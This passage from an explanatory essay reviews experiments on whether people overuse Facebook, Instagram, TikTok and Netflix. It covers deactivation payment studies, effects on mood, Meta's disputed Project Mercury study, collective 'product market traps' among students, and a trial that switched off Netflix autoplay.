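The researchers asked participants for a price three times. The first price, $w_1$, was for the four weeks of the break. As soon as participants knew whether they would have to leave, they named a second price, $w_2$, for staying away during the following four weeks. When the first four weeks were over, they named a third price, $w_3$, for the same later period. The researchers told them that $w_2$ and $w_3$ each had a 50 percent chance of counting.

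When people in the treatment group named their second price, they already knew that they were about to spend a month without Facebook. Anyone who expected to care less about Facebook after a month away could ask for less right then. If they changed their price a month later, either the break had affected them in a way they had not foreseen or something else had happened in the meantime. The control group lived through the same month without the break, so the researchers could use its prices to subtract everything else:

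$$\text{unforeseen effect} = (w_3 - w_2)_{\text{treatment}} - (w_3 - w_2)_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose someone in the treatment group asks for $80 for the first month and, expecting to lose some interest, $70 for the second. After the first month, they ask for only $65 for the second, while people in the control group have raised their prices by $5. The unforeseen effect is (65 − 70) − 5 = −$10. The drop from $80 to $70 isn't counted because this person expected it.

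In the experiment, the control group did raise its prices, and some participants explained that they didn't want to be without Facebook over Thanksgiving. The treatment group lowered its prices. The two changes differed by $14 to $18, or up to 14 percent of what the treatment group had asked for before the break, depending on how the researchers handled extreme answers.

The treatment group's prices had jumped between the first answer and the second, which complicates the result. Some people explained that eight weeks away would be much harder to arrange than four. The researchers also suspect that people who had just seen an offer of $102 took it as a hint about what leaving was worth, an effect called anchoring. If the offer influenced them less a month later, their prices would have fallen partly for that reason, and the break itself would account for less than the full 14 percent.

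### What people get for $100

Economists often treat willingness to accept as a measure of a free product's consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. After weighting the sample to resemble American Facebook users, the researchers estimated an average price of $180 for four weeks without Facebook. For 172 million users, the total is $31 billion. If everyone lowered their price by 14 percent after a month away, the total would be about $27 billion.

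These totals are uncertain, since Allcott and colleagues list other studies with very different prices, including one with an average of $48 for a month. In a survey with hypothetical questions, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein found that the median person would pay $1 a month to use Facebook but would want $59 to give it up. Participants also name their price assuming that everyone else stays on the platform, and some may stay mainly because others do.

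People can value a platform highly overall and still overuse it, as in the earlier example of the evening session. The median price of $100 is also consistent with the 2020 payment experiment, in which people cut down for $2.50 an hour. At about an hour a day, $100 for four weeks is roughly $3.70 an hour, but that is the price of giving up all their time on Facebook. People who can choose which minutes to give up will start with the ones they value least.

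The $100 median price is harder to reconcile with the 80 percent who thought the break was good for them. Part of the explanation is that the median comes from everyone who received an offer, whereas only people who had asked for less than $102 took the long break and judged it. They had also just earned $102, and some may have counted the money among the benefits. People can also be glad they took a break without wanting to take another one for free.

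The control group's answers also make the 80 percent less impressive. That group had left Facebook for only 24 hours, and its members rated their break an average of 1.9 on a scale from -5 (against) to 5 (in favor). The treatment group rated its four-week break 2.3. Many people seem to approve of a break from Facebook regardless of its length. The treatment group was also slightly more inclined than the control group to think that people would miss Facebook if they used it less.

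### Why people used it less afterwards

Lower use after a break has at least three possible explanations. The habit may have weakened, people may have learned that they enjoy life without Facebook more than they expected, or the break may have helped with a self-control problem. In the last case, someone who has long wanted to cut down may use the break to delete the app from their phone or stay logged out.

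In interviews after the experiment, people described changes of the third kind. Some had removed the app and visited Facebook only on a computer, and others went straight to their groups without looking at the news feed. People may do these things to keep to a plan, but they could also do them because they have lost interest.

The explanations differ in how the price people ask to give up the product should change. In the earlier example, a planned session of 30 minutes is worth 90 units, but the actual session of 50 minutes is worth only 50. A person who knows about their temptation would give up the session for 50 units. If a break enabled them to stop after 30 minutes, they would want 90 units, because they would be getting more out of the product. A person who didn't know they overused it would ask for 90 units from the start, and would lower the price only on discovering what their sessions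 were worth. So when better self-control is the only change, use should go down while the price stays the same or goes up.

Later use and ideal use would help to separate the explanations further:

| Explanation | Price after the break | Use in the following months | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker habit, foreseen | as people predicted | creeps back up | people forecast the drop correctly |
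| Weaker habit, not foreseen | lower than predicted | creeps back up | people forecast too much use |
| Learning | lower than predicted | stays down | less effect on people who took a long break recently |
| Better self-control | same or higher | stays down while new routines last | actual use moves closer to ideal use |

Because prices fell in 2018, foreseen habit formation and better self-control can't be the full explanation. This leaves learning and unforeseen habit formation, which the experiment can't separate because the researchers asked about later use only once. In the 2020 payment experiment, use gradually rose again after the payments stopped, which looks more like a habit re-forming than like learning. But those participants had cut down without leaving, and people may learn more from a complete break.

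Neither explanation requires temptation. People might misjudge how a month away from a product will change them even if they never overuse it. The 2018 experiment is therefore better evidence that people misjudge Facebook's value to them than that they fail to resist it. The estimate that 31 percent of social media use comes from self-control problems depends on time limits that the later experiment used and the 2018 experiment did not.

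### Six weeks off before the 2020 election

In 2020, a much larger group of academics and Meta employees repeated the experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the effects on mood. Meta invited the participants and switched off their accounts, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

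All participants had agreed to leave their platform for $25 a week. The researchers randomly chose 27 percent of them to stay away for the six weeks before the presidential election and paid them $150. The control group left for only the first week and received $25. Gentzkow told Nieman Lab (2024) that there is no placebo for Facebook, so participants always know whether they have left. Making everyone leave for at least a week ensured that both groups saw themselves as part of a study about leaving. The results therefore measure the effect of the five additional weeks.

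After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks. The researchers combined the answers into an index and measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary. People who had stayed off Facebook scored 0.060 standard deviations better than the control group, and people who had stayed off Instagram scored 0.041 better. The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance after they corrected for the 61 outcomes they examined across the project.

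About a quarter of participants also let the researchers track their app use on their phones. Leaving Facebook cut their use of its app by 37 minutes a day, but their total app time fell by only 9 minutes because they spent about three quarters of the freed time on other apps. Leaving Instagram cut use of its app by 20 minutes a day, with no detectable change in total app time.

These logs cast doubt on the hour a day that participants reported gaining in 2018. Those participants also reported spending less time on other social media. They may have misremembered, but the rules also differed between the two studies. In 2018, logging in to another app such as Spotify with their Facebook account could reactivate Facebook, whereas in 2020 participants were allowed to do this.

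The logs also make it harder to estimate overuse of a single platform. If someone wants to spend 20 minutes less on Instagram and spends them on TikTok instead, leaving Instagram has not solved their problem. They may like TikTok better, but they may also be tempted by whatever is on their phone, and then they will regret the time they spend on the next app too. The 2020 payment experiment caused no detectable shift to other apps, perhaps because it paid people to cut down on six of the most popular ones at once.

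### Are the gains small?

The improvement of 0.060 standard deviations from leaving Facebook would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The researchers calculate that the average effect on happiness, depression and anxiety across both platforms is equivalent to 3.8 percent of people feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioral therapy improve well-being by about 0.27 standard deviations on average. The gain from leaving Facebook was 22 percent of that, and the gain from leaving Instagram was 15 percent. The 2018 experiment found a somewhat larger gain of 0.09 standard deviations.

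*No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (Nicastro, 2025), an article in the magazine *Reason*, quotes the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, who considers such effects too small to take seriously. Ferguson wants an effect to be at least 0.21 standard deviations before he treats it as real rather than noise, and at least 0.41 before he expects people to notice it in their lives. The first threshold is hard to defend as a test for chance, because chance matters less in larger samples and almost 18,000 people completed the Facebook experiment. It makes more sense as a safeguard against bias. Participants who believe that leaving Facebook is healthy may report feeling slightly better even if leaving didn't help them, and a larger sample doesn't correct this.

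Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue in *Social media is harming adolescents* that effects of this size matter a great deal. They cite a meta-analysis of 32 experiments in which cutting down on social media reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. A meta-analysis by Ferguson found an average effect of 0.088, which could have been due to chance, but Haidt and Rausch object that it included breaks of only a day or two, which tend to make people irritable. In a reanalysis of the same studies, breaks of less than a week made people feel worse by 0.175, while longer ones made them feel better by 0.156.

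Haidt and Rausch then calculate how a modest average gain could affect a population. On a common well-being scale with a mean of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, researchers have used scores below 41 as a sign of probable depression. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, about a third fewer people would score below 41. With the 0.060 from the Facebook experiment, the reduction would be about a tenth. That would still be a lot of people, but the calculation assumes that everyone benefits equally, including those close to the cutoff. The 32 experiments also had only 5,544 participants in total, far fewer than either 2020 experiment, and small studies tend to exaggerate effects when those with disappointing results go unpublished.

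Part of the disagreement is about what such experiments can measure. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that participants quit for a few weeks, after years of use, while their friends stay online. The effect of a whole generation joining social media could be much larger than the effect measured this way. This is a good reason not to conclude from the experiments that social media didn't cause the decline in teenagers' mental health. It matters less for self-control, where the question is whether one person would be better off using a product less while everything else stays the same.

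If people were using the platforms more than they wanted, leaving would probably improve their mood only slightly. In the 2020 experiment with limits, the estimated cost of overuse was about 22 cents a day, and a loss that small would hardly show up in a survey about depression. People can also want things that don't make them happier, such as keeping up with the news, which the participants in 2018 followed less closely while they were off Facebook. The effect on mood therefore can't prove or disprove that people had been using a platform more than they wanted.

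### Project Mercury

Meta also ran its own study of leaving Facebook, which became public through a lawsuit by American school districts against Meta and other companies. The districts' brief, *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), filed in November 2025, quotes internal documents about the study, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on the study in 2020, under the code name Mercury. People who left Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others.

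The districts allege that Meta then canceled further work instead of publishing the results, and blamed the findings on the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another, according to Haidt and Rausch, warned that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco industry's silence about what it knew about cigarettes.

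Meta disputes this account. In a statement quoted by Legal Reader, its spokesman Andy Stone described the study as a pilot to test whether researchers could overcome expectation effects, in which people feel better after leaving Facebook because they expect to. Stone wrote that Meta dropped the study because the pilot didn't overcome them.

Stone's objection is reasonable, and it applies to the published experiments too. The researchers in 2018 tried to check for a related problem by asking participants what they thought the study was meant to show. The effects were similar among those who suspected an agenda against Facebook and those who did not. This makes it less likely that people were trying to please the researchers, but they may still have felt better because they expected to. A control group that leaves for one week, as in 2020, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

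But Meta could still have published the pilot along with its weaknesses, despite doubts about expectation effects. The evidence so far on whether its motive was to hide the results or to drop a failed method consists of passages chosen by its opponents and a short public reply. The US District Court for the Northern District of California has since refused to decide one of the districts' cases in the companies' favor without a trial. The ruling means that a jury could reasonably side with the district, but it doesn't settle what Meta's motives were.

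Even on the districts' account, Project Mercury is evidence only that Meta knew people felt better after a week away, not that it knew they were using Facebook more than they wanted to. An internal exchange that Haidt and Rausch reproduce comes closer to showing that Meta knew this. A member of Meta's data science team listed reasons to worry about self-control, including an experiment in which a month away from Facebook had improved well-being, a description that fits the 2018 experiment. A senior colleague replied that some users were clearly addicted, and worried that the goal of increasing the number of sessions encouraged Meta to make its product more addictive "without providing much more value".

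## College students who would prefer that nobody used TikTok or Instagram

The deactivation experiments asked people to leave a platform while everyone else stayed, so the prices partly reflect the invitations, jokes and news they would miss. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tried to measure how much this matters for TikTok and Instagram. Students wanted about $50 on average to give up either app on their own for four weeks, yet about half would have paid to have everyone at their university, themselves included, give it up.

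The researchers call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do but would be better off if nobody did. Their later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), describes how a trap can form. The first people to join a platform usually like it. As it grows, staying away becomes more unpleasant, and eventually people join who were happier before the platform existed.

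### Three questions about leaving

In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited students from 365 American universities through College Pulse, a company that surveys students. Their main analysis covers 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Another 272 students answered the same questions about map apps such as Google Maps, which few people use to keep up with their friends.

The researchers first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. Students chose between keeping the account and deactivating it for a given sum, which went up or down until the researchers knew each student's price to within $20. As in the 2018 Facebook study, a computer picked the actual offer at random, so students had nothing to gain by exaggerating and could miss a deal they wanted.

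The researchers then asked students how much they would want to be paid for leaving as part of a mass deactivation. The researchers said they would carry it out if they recruited more than two thirds of the students at a university. They would offer every participating student money to leave, and expected about 90 percent to comply.

Finally, the researchers asked students to decide for everyone. One randomly chosen student's decision would either leave things as they were or make all participating students, including the chosen one, deactivate their accounts. The others would receive exactly enough money to make them willing to deactivate, so the student had no reason to feel guilty about them. The researchers then asked students who chose the mass deactivation without payment whether they would still choose it if they could have $20, $100 or some other sum for leaving things as they were.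 The money they turned down is what they would pay for everyone to deactivate.

| Average per user, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| Payment wanted for leaving when others are leaving too | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| Payment wanted for having everyone leave | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |
| Share who would have everyone leave without payment | 60% | 46% | about 27% |
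| Share who would prefer a world without the app | 33% | 57% | 5% |

A negative payment means that students would pay. The 27 percent for maps follows from the paper's regression estimates, and the last row comes from a survey question that involved no payment.

The average is clearly below zero for TikTok but not for Instagram, where answers varied so much that the margin of error is about $14 either way. Instagram users were split almost evenly, and slightly more than half would not have agreed to have everyone leave unless they were paid.

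### Why students stay

Together, the three TikTok prices show why students stay on an app they would like to see gone. If a month in which nobody at the university uses TikTok counts as zero, the average user values the current situation at −$24. Leaving alone would be $55 worse, at −$79. Using TikTok after the others have left would be worth $39.

| | Other students use TikTok | Other students have left |
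|---|---|---|
| The student uses TikTok | −$24 | $39 |
| The student does not | −$79 | $0 |

The student is better off using TikTok whatever the others do. But when everyone uses it, each ends up at −$24 instead of zero. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to leave would be hard to keep, because each student would gain $39 by going back.

It is odd that TikTok would be worth $63 more to a student once other students have left. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that students may enjoy being among the few with access, or may prefer following the wider world on TikTok to dealing with people they know there. Alternatively, students' answers about everyone leaving may have been too negative.

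### Why the trap needs no self-control problem

This example doesn't involve temptation, because the student uses TikTok exactly as much as they planned to. The plan is sensible given what the other students are doing.

Temptation would not produce the same pattern of prices. Students named all their prices in advance, so if they expected to overuse an app so badly that it made them worse off, they should have been willing to quit on their own without being paid. Only 8 percent of TikTok users and 14 percent of Instagram users were. Students who didn't foresee their overuse would not have factored it into any of their prices, including their price for having everyone quit.

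The two explanations also predict different reactions to a personal time limit. A limit helps people resist temptation, but it doesn't help someone who uses the app to avoid being left out, because their friends will keep using it. That person would not pay for a limit and should be able to forecast their own use correctly.

In the 2020 experiment with payments and limits, people gave up money to keep limits that affected nobody else, and they slightly underestimated their future use. Fear of missing out explains neither result, so the trap can't replace self-control problems as an explanation. But the experiment could not detect a trap. By its estimate, self-control problems accounted for 31 percent of use, and the other 69 percent may include use that people would happily give up if their friends did too.

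The explanations make different predictions about people who don't use an app. Other people's temptation doesn't harm them directly, but they can still suffer from being left out. Of the students who didn't use TikTok, 83 percent would have paid for others to leave it, and the average amount was $65. That is close to the $79 that the table implies for users who left alone. But non-users may just disapprove of TikTok, and the researchers had only 25 non-users of Instagram to compare them with.

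The researchers also asked users who preferred a world without the app why they still used it. Among Instagram users, 76 percent mentioned missing out and 11 percent mentioned addiction or a lack of self-control. Among TikTok users, the figures were 40 and 33 percent. One student worried about being "completely out of the loop", while another wrote, "It's very addicting and I cannot stop." Both problems seem to exist, with exclusion mattering more on Instagram than on TikTok and self-control mattering less.

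But the answers to a related question fit the theory less well. When the researchers asked Instagram users how they would feel if only they left, 38 percent of those who wanted Instagram gone mentioned missing out, compared with 41 percent of those who wanted to keep it. About a third of those who wanted it gone said they wouldn't mind being the only one to leave, and if that is true, fear of exclusion can't be what keeps them on Instagram.

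A company can profit from excluding non-users without tempting anyone. Bursztyn and colleagues point to Apple, whose iPhones show messages from Android phones in green instead of blue, which makes it obvious who doesn't own an iPhone. They also mention Instagram posts that disappear after a short time, so people who stay away never see them. Features like these can increase usage by making it worse not to use a product, so a company that selects features by their effect on usage would keep them.

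### When one person's overuse draws in others

Temptation and exclusion can also reinforce each other. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues suggest that one person's overuse might lead friends to use a platform more, but they did not measure this.

The earlier example of an evening session shows how this could happen. On their own, people plan to stop after 30 minutes, but temptation keeps them on the app for 50. Suppose each minute their friends spend on the app raises the value of each of their own minutes there by 0.1, relative to staying away. If everyone is alike, they all spend 60 minutes without temptation and 100 with it.

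If one person sets a limit that removes their temptation while their friends stay at 100 minutes, that person's use falls to 80 minutes. If everyone sets such a limit, each person's use falls to 60. One person's limit therefore removes only half of the 40 minutes that the group's temptation adds to their use. The 2020 experiment gave limits to people whose friends mostly had none, so the experiment missed part of the effect of self-control problems if friends influence each other this way.

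Whether the friends' influence is bad depends on where the extra 0.1 comes from. Friends may make the app more fun, or make being away from it more unpleasant. People would spend the same number of minutes on it in both cases, so we can't tell from usage data which it is.

### How far to trust the prices

No mass deactivation took place. College Pulse had reached about 7 percent of undergraduates at the universities in the study, far short of two thirds. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions came close to deception, but write that they saw no other practical way to ask the question with real money at stake. Participants in the Instagram and maps surveys put the chance of reaching two thirds at about 45 percent, and Instagram users who thought it more likely were no less willing to pay for everyone to leave. Still, each student had only a tiny chance of making the decision, so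 choosing the mass deactivation was an easy way to express disapproval of social media.

Only 5 percent of students wanted a world without map apps, yet about 27 percent would have had everyone give them up for a month without payment. The average payment students wanted for giving up the apps was also $32 lower if everyone else gave them up too, although hardly anyone fears being left out by not using Google Maps. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest this may be because students dislike large technology companies or seeing other people on their phones.

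If the same motives lowered the social media prices by $32, the corrected value of having the app around would be positive for both apps, at about $8 for TikTok and $26 for Instagram. This correction is crude, especially for TikTok, which the researchers studied separately. Both values would still be well below the price of quitting alone, and many students would still be in a trap. But the correction would remove the most striking result, that the average TikTok user would be better off if the app disappeared from campus.

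Sixty percent of the TikTok users wanted everyone to leave the app for four weeks, but only 33 percent wanted a world without it. Some people may like the idea of a shared break from an app they are glad exists. That can't fully explain the results, because more Instagram users wanted a world without the app than wanted everyone to take a month off.

The students who took part were probably more critical of social media than those who declined. Only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to join the deactivation study, which required them to share their account names and screenshots of their phone use. Among Instagram users who declined, 39 percent preferred a world without the app, compared with 57 percent of those in the final sample. Across the two groups combined, roughly 47 percent preferred a world without Instagram.

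Students may also be unusually likely to be left out if they quit an app. Participants estimated that 60 percent of their mutual friends on Instagram were fellow college students. An adult whose friends are scattered across several apps may lose less by leaving one, so we can't assume that the same share of older users is trapped. On the other hand, even a successful campus deactivation would have left many of the students' friends online, so it may have offered less relief than a world without the app.

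### Can a trap be worth billions?

Other researchers have found that people value social media very highly. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025) surveyed 19,923 American users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X. The average amount users wanted to be paid to give up a platform for a month ranged from $78 for X to $101 for Facebook. Multiplied by the number of users, these amounts come to between $53 billion and $215 billion a year, depending on the platform.

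These figures don't contradict the student experiment, because they are prices for leaving alone. Such a price combines two things:

$$\text{price of leaving alone} = \text{value of the app existing} - \text{value of being left out}$$

Someone who gets $90 of enjoyment from an app and wouldn't mind being left out will ask for $90 to give it up. Another person, compared with the app not existing, is $10 worse off using it and $100 worse off being the only one without it, so they will also ask for $90. Their prices add up to $180, but the app's existence is worth only $80 to the two of them together.

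Aral and colleagues also estimated how much of a platform's value comes from a user's own connections, by comparing people who had many connections with people who had few. The share ranged from 8.1 percent on X to 23.7 percent on Facebook. These figures may understate the role of exclusion, because a student can feel left out when classmates discuss a TikTok trend, however many accounts that student follows. The researchers also didn't vary the number of connections at random, so people with many connections may value a platform more for other reasons.

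### What happens when people leave together

In January 2025, there was a real chance that all TikTok users in the United States would lose the app at once, because a law required its Chinese owner to sell it or accept a ban. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) asked 900 users aged 18 to 27 how much they would want to be paid to give up Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat. If they alone lost TikTok, about as many would value Snapchat more as would value it less. If everyone lost TikTok, the share who would value Snapchat more was 15 percentage points larger than the share who would value it less. People evidently expected their friends to move to Snapchat. This supports the idea that an app's value depends on where everyone else is, but it doesn't show that these users wanted TikTok banned.

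The same researchers report on a challenge in which more than 800 undergraduates at the University of Chicago agreed to limit TikTok and Instagram to a combined hour a day for two weeks. For every 10 minutes they cut, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps. In earlier studies of people who left on their own, 9 to 41 percent of the time they saved went to other social apps. The challenge had no randomized control group, and two of the researchers own shares in NOMO, a company Bursztyn founded and runs, which supplied data for the study. If the result holds up, friends who leave one app together may move to another together.

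## Switching off autoplay on Netflix

Unlike the experiments with payments, limits and breaks, which left the platforms unchanged, a study by Brennan Schaffner and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested a single feature, Netflix's autoplay, which starts the next episode automatically. Critics often cite autoplay as exploitative design, and US lawmakers have proposed banning it for children. In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), the researchers report that people who switched it off watched 21 minutes a day less than people who kept it on. It is harder to tell whether people had wanted to watch for those extra 21 minutes.

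### How autoplay works

When an episode's closing credits begin, Netflix shows a button for the next one. Autoplay is on by default, so the next episode starts after five seconds unless the viewer does something. If autoplay is off, the button still appears, but the next episode starts only when someone presses it.

The end of an episode is a stopping cue, a natural break at which a person decides whether to go on. Autoplay shortens the break and starts the next episode unless the viewer intervenes, so doing nothing no longer ends the viewing. Schaffner argues in the University of Chicago's *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay* that five seconds is hardly long enough for people to think about why they opened Netflix.

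Netflix launched autoplay in August 2012 as "post-play", with a 15-second countdown, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix launches ‘Post-play’ experience* (2012). By January 2014, viewers could turn it off in their account settings, according to Engadget's *Netflix 'post-play' feature that automatically jumps to the next episode* (2014). Even with autoplay on, Netflix stopped after a couple of episodes and waited for a response, so one stopping cue remained.

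During their experiment in the summer of 2023, the researchers found the setting to turn off autoplay only in the browser version of Netflix, although 92 percent of their participants usually watched on a television. Netflix's current help page, *How to autoplay the next episode*, also describes a setting in the phone and tablet app.

### The experiment

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. They looked for people who watched Netflix at least three times a week and had never turned off autoplay. Of the 92 they invited, 78 finished, and the analysis included 76, with 38 in each group. A browser extension checked that everyone kept the assigned setting, which applied to all their devices.

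Participants requested their viewing records from Netflix under privacy laws that let people obtain the data a company holds about them, then gave the records to the researchers. The records listed what each participant's profile had played and for how long during the 10-to-17-day experiment and the six months before it. The researchers counted viewings less than 10 minutes apart as one session.

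| Measure | Average in the previous six months | Effect of switching off autoplay |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing per day | about 50 minutes | −21.0 minutes |
| Length of a session | 55.9 minutes | −17.6 minutes |
| Pause between viewings in a session | about 1 minute | +24.4 seconds |
| Time between sessions | about 18 hours | no clear change |

Daily viewing rose in both groups during the experiment, but by 21 minutes less in the group without autoplay. The researchers attribute the increase to the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behavior because they know they are being studied. They think taking part reminded people of Netflix and made them open it more often. Sessions got shorter without autoplay but stayed about the same length in the control group.

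### Why the extra seconds can't explain the difference

Without autoplay, people took about 24 seconds longer to get from one viewing to the next. To lose 17.6 minutes this way, they would have needed

$$\frac{17.6 \times 60}{24.4} \approx 43$$

pauses in every session. But in the six months before the experiment, participants had about 26,000 viewings that came to 682,000 minutes, or 26 minutes each. A typical session of 56 minutes therefore had about two viewings and one pause. The added waiting took up less than half a minute, and nearly all of the reduction must have come from episodes that didn't start or didn't finish.

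By a rough calculation, the chance of continuing after each viewing would have to fall from about 53 percent to about 32 percent to shorten a 55.9-minute session by 17.6 minutes. If another viewing follows each one with probability c, a session has 1/(1 − c) viewings on average. At 26 minutes per viewing, the original session has 2.15 viewings and the shorter one has 1.47.

Netflix records what it plays even when nobody is watching, so the shorter sessions without autoplay may not come entirely from people deciding differently when they had to press a button. Several participants said they used Netflix to relax or fall asleep, and others had it on in the background while gaming or crocheting. One wrote that without autoplay they often didn't start the next episode if they were busy cleaning. If autoplay ran two more 26-minute episodes for a sleeping viewer in one session out of three, it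 would add about 17 minutes to the average session. One in three seems too often for unwatched episodes to explain the whole difference, but they could explain part of it.

### A large effect from a small sample

To judge whether the differences could be due to chance, the researchers looked at how much each group's average viewing had fluctuated before the experiment. They then calculated how often two randomly chosen earlier periods would differ as much as the groups did during the experiment. This would happen 1.3 percent of the time for session length and about 70 percent of the time for the time between sessions. If both groups fluctuated about equally, the session-length result implies a 95 percent interval of roughly 4 to 31 minutes for the reduction.

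Even the range of 4 to 31 minutes is probably too narrow. Nobody was taking part in a study during the earlier periods, so the fluctuations don't include differences in how people react to being studied. The control group's increase suggests that this reaction can be larger than the effect of autoplay. With 38 people per group, a few who reacted strongly could shift the result. The researchers also removed some people who failed to switch off autoplay as instructed, which could happen in only one group. Those who did switch it off may have guessed that they were supposed to watch less.

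Experiments that meet Netflix's own standards of precision find much smaller effects from changes to recommendations. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes one in which better recommendations raised viewing hours by 0.37 percent. It also cites an estimate that returning to the main recommendation algorithm of ten years ago would cut the number of days on which people watch anything by 4 percent. The autoplay experiment's estimated effect of 21 minutes is 42 percent of what participants watched beforehand. Autoplay runs after every episode, so it may well matter more than slightly better recommendations, but a gap this wide suggests that its true effect is smaller than 21 minutes.

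Shared viewing also complicates the results, because participants shared their accounts with about two other people on average and watched alone only about half the time. The researchers excluded other people's profiles, but when a couple watches together, the participant's viewing record reflects a joint decision. The researchers also didn't track other streaming services, so participants may have spent some of the 21 minutes on YouTube or Hulu, much as people who left Facebook moved to other apps.

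### Did viewers want the extra episodes?

The researchers didn't ask participants how much they wanted to watch. Before the experiment, 95 percent agreed that they were in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and 84 percent that they watched a reasonable amount. People who are naive about their self-control problems might say the same, and fewer than one in five participants kept track of how many episodes they watched. Although all participants had autoplay on, 62 percent disagreed that they liked Netflix to play things automatically.

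At the end of the study, about half of the people who had switched off autoplay planned to turn it back on, about a third planned to leave it off, and the rest were undecided. These plans are closer to choices made in advance, which Allcott and colleagues use to tell addictive features from engaging ones. By that test, autoplay may be addictive for about a third of these viewers and not for about half. But leaving it off took no effort, and one person wanted it back on only because they liked putting things back the way they were. Participants also didn't know the results, and someone who learned that autoplay added 17 minutes to their sessions might have chosen differently. By excluding anyone who had ever turned autoplay off before, the researchers also left out the people most likely to dislike it.

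Those who wanted autoplay back mostly mentioned convenience. One didn't want to leave a comfortable bed to look for the remote. Convenience could also explain why people watched less without autoplay, since some episodes are worth watching only if they start by themselves. If so, the episodes people skipped weren't worth the small effort of pressing a button. Autoplay's main benefit would then be saving people effort on episodes they would have watched anyway, and the additional viewing would be worth very little.

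If temptation explains the additional episodes, viewers would earlier have preferred not to watch some of them. Viewing records would look the same whether or not temptation was the cause. People who wished they had watched the skipped episodes could have come back sooner to watch them. The researchers saw no sign of this, but they could easily have overlooked a modest change in such a small sample.

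In *Designed to binge* (2025), a survey of 287 young adults, those who found autoplay more useful felt less manipulated by it. That makes sense for someone who plans to watch four episodes. It could also mean people who enjoy a feature are slower to notice its effect on them.

The best evidence that some of the viewing is unwanted comes from interviews. In *Don't Let Netflix Drive the Bus*, Schaffner, Stefanescu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 regular Netflix users, who said that autoplay and the lack of stopping cues often led them to watch more than they had planned. The interviews don't measure how much more they watched. Many of these users also used Netflix to unwind or escape, and were often happy to give up some control.

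### What YouTube users said about control

Researchers had found similar complaints about YouTube. In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021), Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues asked 120 American users to name three things about the mobile app that made them feel most in control of their time and three that made them feel least in control. Users mentioned autoplay 32 times, and 87 percent of the time they said it gave them less control. They mentioned recommendations 128 times, and 77 percent of those mentions were negative.

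Playlists came up 39 times, always positively, even though YouTube also plays their videos automatically. People therefore don't seem to object to autoplay itself. They had chosen the videos on a playlist themselves, and some described its end as a good place to stop, whereas recommendations, like other endless feeds, never run out. Netflix's autoplay falls in between. Viewers choose the series, and the season eventually ends, but they haven't decided how many episodes to watch that evening.

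In 13 design sessions with other YouTube users, the same researchers found that people wanted more control when they had something specific in mind, such as cooking a recipe, and were content to let the app take over when they just wanted to relax. Many people watch Netflix to relax, so the complaints about YouTube may not apply to it as strongly. The survey also measured how people felt about features, not how much longer the features kept them watching.

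### Why Netflix has autoplay

The charge of exploitation also depends on whether Netflix chose autoplay because it makes people watch more. The company presents autoplay as a convenience, but its co-founder Reed Hastings, whom Lukoff and colleagues quote, once said that Netflix competes with sleep for its customers' time.

More specific evidence comes from an anonymous forum commenter quoted by Ather in *Netflix's 'autoplay' button creator reveals its shocking origin story*. The commenter claimed to have built the feature and wrote that it increased hours watched more than anything else the team had tested. The team supposedly tried countdowns of 5, 10 and 15 seconds and found that 10 seconds increased viewing most. Some colleagues suspected that the gains came partly from episodes playing when nobody was watching. Nobody has verified this account. If it is true, Netflix chose autoplay at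 least partly because it increased usage.

### Later research

Nobody appears to have repeated the Netflix experiment. *Preventing users from going down rabbit holes of extreme video content*, a later study with 394 people, compared manual play with autoplay that people could switch off and autoplay that they couldn't. As Penn State describes them, its findings are about whether people felt they were falling down a rabbit hole, not how long they would have kept watching at home.

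*A Systematic Review of User Experiments Measuring the Effects of Dark Patterns* (Schaffner, Heysen and Chetty, 2026) reviews experiments on a wider range of manipulative designs. Schaffner said in the University of Chicago's *From Dark Patterns Research to Landmark Litigation* that these designs make people lose time, money and privacy. This makes it more plausible that small changes to an interface can have large effects, but a hidden fee or a confusing cookie banner works differently from a countdown between episodes.

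A larger experiment could settle much of the question by asking viewers at the start of an evening how many episodes they want to watch. Autoplay should help people reach that number if it mainly saves effort, and lead them to exceed it if it works through temptation. The researchers who ran the Netflix experiment suggest letting viewers set how many episodes can play before autoplay stops. This setting would restore a stopping cue at a point viewers chose, and the numbers they entered would show how much they had meant to watch.

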